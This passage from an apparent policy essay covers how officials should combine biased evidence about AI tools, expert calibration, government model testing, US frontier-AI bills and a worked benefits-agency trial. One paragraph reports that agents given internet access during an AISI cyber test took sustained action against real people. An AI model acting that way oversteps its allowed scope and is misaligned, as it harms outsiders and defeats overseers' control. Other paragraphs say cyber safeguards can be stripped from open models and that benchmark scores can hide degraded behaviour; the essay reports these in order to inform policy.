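The agency can estimate *s* from how much the reports differ, but not *t*, because every report from a source contains the same bias. For example, if a thousand users all overrate a tool by about an hour, their reports will still agree closely.

The agency has to compare the source's past averages with measured results. Suppose the users' average was too high by 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 hours in four earlier trials and too low by 0.1 hours in a fifth. They overestimated by 0.24 hours on average, so the agency should subtract that from the next survey's result. The errors varied around this average by about a quarter of an hour, which is a reasonable value for *t*.

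Only one such trial seems to exist, METR's from 2025. A single trial suggests which way users are biased but can't show how much that bias varies between workplaces, so for now the agency has to set *t* by judgement. It can still check whether its decision depends on that judgement. Setting the users' *t* at 0.2 raises the combined estimate of the time saved to 45 minutes, and setting it at 0.6 lowers the estimate to 32. A tool that costs the equivalent of 15 minutes a day looks worth buying in either case.

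Correcting estimates for bias can go wrong when respondents know about the bias, as METR's staff did. If they have already lowered their estimates, subtracting the usual overestimate would correct the same error twice.

### When averaging is the wrong thing to do

The calculation assumes that the two sources have unrelated biases, but users and analysts may have read the same company announcements. If their biases have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the best combined estimate is 0.066 instead of 0.052, which is still lower than the variance of either source alone. If the analysts' reports only summarize what users told them, they add no information.

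The two sources may also be measuring different things. Users describe tasks they chose, while trials measure assigned tasks, possibly with a different model. A large disagreement would suggest that this is happening. Given the agency's figures, two accurate estimates of the same quantity would typically differ by about half an hour, so a difference of 0.8 hours is not surprising. If they differed by two hours, the agency should stop averaging them and find out what each source had measured.

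For some questions, policymakers should never average conflicting evidence. If nine experts say a break-in is impossible and one team demonstrates one that works, it is possible, and averaging the ten views to get a 10% probability would be wrong. Averages can also hide rare disasters. For example, a tool that saves everyone half an hour a day may occasionally ruin somebody's claim.

People may also change their answers when they know how the answers will be used. Caseworkers have a reason to give a low estimate if they know a high one will put a colleague out of work, and a high estimate if they want to keep the tool. Errors in past surveys, where nothing depended on the answers, are then a poor guide to the errors in new ones.

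### Should people who disagree split the difference?

Philosophers have argued for about twenty years about a simpler version of the problem, in which two equally able people reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

In an example from David Christensen's 2007 paper "Epistemology of Disagreement", two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at this, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. Adam Elga defended a similar rule the same year in "Reflection and Disagreement". He argues that if you always sided with yourself against someone you considered an equally good judge, then after enough disagreements you would conclude that you had been right more often than they had, without having checked a single answer. He considers this absurd, so he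 thinks you should give their opinion as much weight as yours.

His rule depends on how reliable you would have thought the other person before you learned what they believed about the disputed question. On this view, a programmer can't dismiss an analyst just for being sceptical about AI, but can give the analyst less weight for having read only studies of GPT-4o, because that is a reason for doubt whatever the analyst concluded.

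Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose two analysts read the same trial report, which supports a 30% chance that a tool is worth buying. One reads it correctly and says 30%, while the other misreads it and says 70%. If they split the difference, they end up at 50%, which gives the mistake as much weight as the correct reading. In "Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence" (2010), Kelly argues that they should consider the total evidence, which includes the report and the fact that an able colleague read it differently. On this view, the analyst who read the report correctly should move less than the one who misread it.

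The usual reply is that the analyst who misread the report feels just as sure as the one who read it correctly. Kelly's rule may describe what the two ought to believe, but it does not help them find out who made the mistake. A policymaker is better placed, because they can give the report to a third person who does not know what the first two concluded. Kelly's advice is more useful when this kind of check is possible. If a company has removed the evidence from the published version, for example, there may be little to go on except the two analysts' past reliability.

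Direct users and outside analysts have mostly seen different evidence, so averaging their estimates can go badly wrong even if both have reasoned perfectly. Suppose a user and an analyst each start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a tool is good enough for some job. The user's test results are four times as likely if the tool is good enough as if it isn't, which should raise the user's probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The analyst reads an independent study of equal strength and also reaches 80%. The average is 80%, but someone who had seen both the tests and the study should multiply the odds, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%.

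The strength of the evidence matters when the two disagree. If the user's evidence justified 99% and the analyst's justified 20%, averaging the two figures would give about 60%, while combining the evidence with the same calculation would give 96%. This calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. If both people had watched the same demonstration, they would have one piece of evidence between them, and 80% would be right.

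Policymakers should ask both users and outside analysts what they observed before asking what they concluded. Users can say how many tasks they tried, which model they used, and how they knew whether an answer was right. Analysts can give the same details for the studies they rely on. This takes longer than inviting an enthusiast and a sceptic to a hearing and choosing a position between theirs, but the outcome of such a hearing depends mostly on who was invited.

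### Scoring the experts

When the evidence is too scattered to combine directly, officials have to ask for opinions. The techniques listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers a series of questionnaires to try to reach a consensus. This can bring out information that only some members have, but if all the members share a bias, their consensus will be biased too.

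Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that tests the experts first. They answer the question of interest and others from the same field whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Out of 20 true values, about two should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. If six do, the expert has probably been overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about 1% of the time. The method gives more weight to well-calibrated experts, and among those to the ones with narrower ranges, because anyone can be right by giving a range too wide to be useful.

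In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this on 33 studies. They used some of the questions with known answers to set the weights and the rest to check the results. The weighted panels beat simple averages in 26 of the studies. Cooke was testing his own method, and the experts worked in many fields other than AI, but the results were checked against known answers.

A panel on AI in office work should be tested with questions about office work, because people who can predict next year's benchmark scores may know little about what happens in an office. The benefits agency might ask its experts what share of last month's AI-drafted letters a supervisor had to correct, then check their answers against its records. If the panel included both direct users and outside analysts, their answers to such questions would also show whether each group tended to guess too high or too low, which the agency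 needs to know to estimate the shared bias.

### Testing current models in government

Governments can avoid the long delays of academic publishing by testing models themselves. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and AISI published its test results for the model on 1 December.

AISI can also measure what these models do without their cyber safeguards. Most outside analysts, such as a university team with an ordinary account, can't do this because the public versions have the safeguards in place. This matters for policy because thieves could steal a model, and anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, whose files are free to download. AISI estimates that leading open models now match closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that pattern holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2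 Astra at some point between March and June 2027. Constantin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

AISI worked with the newest models daily, but its own expectations were still inaccurate. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier and much easier AISI test, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder tests, and models completed the hardest one within eight months. AISI said the speed of progress had caught it off guard, according to the AFP report *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026). Its tests measured what the models could do in December, but testing in April had not enabled it to predict those results.

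Testing AI for dangerous abilities is dangerous. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents it had given internet access for a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only around the end of September. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests. During such a pause, a government that relies on one testing body gets no new results on the risks it most wants to know about.

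The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews published evidence and runs no tests of its own. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries, and the report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. It came out in February and covers work published before December 2025, so its descriptions of what AI can do went out of date quickly. It states that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Three months later, the best result on the stricter version of METR's time horizon was just over three hours.

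Its account of why tests mislead has held up better. It cites a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed much the same. An official who had seen only the scores would have had no reason to prefer the original models. The experts also note that companies have more capable systems in-house than the public can use, so even an up-to-date review of published evidence lags behind the models developers are using.

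### Trying it, and counting what goes wrong

An official whose view of AI comes from using a free chatbot in 2024 can correct much of that view by spending an afternoon with a current model. But the official will then be a direct user who has tried only a few tasks, probably easy ones.

A department could test an AI tool on 20 tasks picked at random from work it finished last month, so that it already knows what a good answer looks like. Someone skilled with the tool would run the tasks on a current model, and a colleague would grade the results without knowing which were the AI's. If 14 passed, the true success rate for such tasks would probably be between 48% and 85%. That range is too wide for choosing between two similar products, but it is enough to rule out the view that AI can't do the work at all. Officials should read about the tool's known failures before they start, because people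 take warnings less seriously once they have had some experience without problems.

A trial of 20 tasks will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000, so governments need reports from the people who come across such faults. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, covering incident reporting, transparency and safety frameworks (a developer's published plan for managing its models' risks).

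The number of incident reports is a bad measure of whether AI is getting safer. If developers report 10 incidents one year and 40 the next, after a new law has raised the share of incidents that get reported from 5% to 25%, the true number has fallen from 200 to 160 even though reports have quadrupled. The true number would also have to be compared with how much people used AI, such as how many sessions they ran, and mostly only developers have that data. Reports are still very useful for finding out what kinds of things go wrong, so that testers can look for them deliberately.

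When a government body runs a randomised trial, it can learn much more at almost no extra cost by asking everyone involved beforehand what they expect and afterwards what they think happened. METR's 2025 trial did this, so it is still useful even though the tools it tested are out of date. If ten public bodies did the same, they could begin to work out how much weight to give each kind of evidence, which nobody can calculate now.

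### What Congress is considering

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and give the government some power to block dangerous ones. They differ over who would do the testing.

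| Proposal | Who would test models | What the results could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

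A government evaluator inside a company would see the stronger internal models and could watch how staff use them, making the evaluator something between an analyst and a user. METR's staff had similar access at Anthropic, but only by invitation. Representative Celeste Maloy said in support of the SAFE AI Act that it "brings in an outside set of eyes", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office.

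Industry has objected to this sort of access. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes NetChoice, a technology industry group, warning that a bill's audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk. The concern is reasonable, since an auditor who works with several competitors learns things that each would want to know about the others. But it is a better argument for controlling what auditors may pass on than for having no auditors.

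The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier proposal, points out that a testing requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the agency responsible for it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier release. The institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry, which does not yet exist.

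As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills mainly concern what models can do before release. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want companies to report incidents, which would provide some evidence from use. None of the main provisions would measure how often AI succeeds in ordinary work or how much time it saves. Those priorities may be right for a law about catastrophic risks, but officials making decisions about jobs, schools or hospitals would still have to collect that evidence themselves.

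### Acting before the evidence is firm

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. At the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, the best models improve by about 21 points in that time, nearly twice the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Any evidence Congress has when it votes will be about much weaker models than the ones the law first applies to.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the evidence dilemma. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

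Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, thinks waiting is the bigger mistake. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) compares AI with social media, where in his view Congress let companies regulate themselves and still hasn't corrected the mistake. The strongest support for his position is that some evidence of a danger appears only when the harm occurs. If even AISI did not foresee the latest advance, a legislature that waits for firm evidence may not get it until there is an attack.

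The case for waiting is that rules written too soon can become outdated and hard to replace. Some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That seemed a sensible measure of capability when more training was the main way to improve a model. Developers can now also improve results by letting a model use more computing power while it answers, so such a threshold may miss capable models. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule, or have found that it keeps out competitors, may resist replacing it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI out of concern that overregulation would discourage AI development.

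The two sides are often worried about different mistakes. A bad reporting rule costs money but can be repealed, while an attack on a power grid can't be undone. The possibility of irreversible harm is a good reason to act on weaker evidence, but only if the proposed rule would prevent that harm. It also matters whether waiting would produce any evidence. A three-month delay for a trial to finish is easier to justify than an open-ended delay for research that nobody has commissioned.

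Rules that require companies to test models and report incidents are easier to defend early, because they produce evidence for later decisions. A legislature can also decide in advance how it will respond to a particular test result. For example, it might require operators of power stations to meet a higher security standard once any openly available model can break into a network like AISI's. People who disagree about how soon that will happen can still agree on the rule, and if it never happens, the operators pay nothing. But operators may need more time to prepare than the rule allows, so this approach works best when models pass the test well before they become dangerous.

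### One decision, worked through

The benefits agency is deciding whether to let AI draft the letters that tell people whether they qualify for help. Each of its 1,000 caseworkers sends about ten of these letters a day. Combining reports from four caseworkers who tried the tool with the four published trials gave an estimated saving of 40 minutes per caseworker per day. The tool costs as much as 15 minutes of a caseworker's time each day, so the net saving is 25 minutes, or two and a half minutes per letter.

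Serious mistakes matter more here than the time saved. The agency's audits show that 0.3% of letters written without AI, or about 30 a day, contain a serious mistake, such as refusing money to someone who is entitled to it. The four caseworkers have sent 300 AI-drafted letters and noticed no serious mistakes. But even if 1% of AI-drafted letters had serious mistakes, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in 300. This record is therefore compatible with anything from no serious mistakes to about 100 a day if AI drafted all the agency's letters. The analysts have found a paper in which AI got 4% of benefit questions wrong, but the model tested was older and had no access to the agency's rules.

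The agency decides that a serious mistake does as much harm as losing 20 hours of staff time. This is a moral judgement as well as a financial one, and neither users nor analysts can make it for the agency. By that measure, saving two and a half minutes per letter offsets about 0.2 extra mistakes per 100 letters. The tool is therefore worth having if the error rate, which is 0.3% without it, stays below 0.5% with it. The evidence so far is nowhere near enough to tell whether it does.

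A trial could show whether the tool changes the error rate. The agency randomly assigns 100 caseworkers to work with or without the tool for eight weeks, which produces about 20,000 letters in each group. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 0.5% from one of 0.3%, auditors who don't know which letters AI drafted must check about 15,600 from each group, and somewhat more if a few careless caseworkers make most of the mistakes. At five minutes a letter, this takes 2,600 hours. If the tool works well, giving it to everyone will save more than 400 hours a day, which will make up for the time spent on the audit in under seven working days.

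The agency could also give everyone the tool at once. If the tool causes no extra mistakes, this would save nearly 16,700 hours over the eight weeks the trial would have taken. If the error rate is 1%, there would be 2,800 extra wrong decisions in the same period, which the agency counts as a loss of 56,000 hours. If these were the only two possibilities, the agency should wait for the trial if it thinks the worse one is more than about 30% likely. It should wait even if the chance is somewhat lower, because without a comparison group it might still not notice the mistakes after eight weeks.

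Before running the trial, the agency writes down its rule for deciding and asks the caseworkers and its analysts what they expect. The tool saves each caseworker 35 minutes a day. The caseworkers who used it believe it saved them 65, and the analysts had predicted 20. Of the letters written with AI, 0.35% are seriously wrong, compared with 0.30% of the others. After paying for the tool and allowing six minutes a day for the extra mistakes, the agency gains 14 minutes a day per caseworker. The difference in error rates is uncertain, but even at the top of its 95% range, about 0.18 percentage points, the agency would lose only about a minute a day per caseworker, so it gives everyone the tool.

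The agency has also learned that its caseworkers overestimated the time saved by 30 minutes and its analysts underestimated it by 15. When the supplier replaces the model, the agency can run a sample of old letters through the new one to look for new kinds of mistake, survey the caseworkers again and subtract 30 minutes from their new estimate. One trial is weak evidence for that correction, so the agency allows for a wide margin of error and schedules another trial for the following year.
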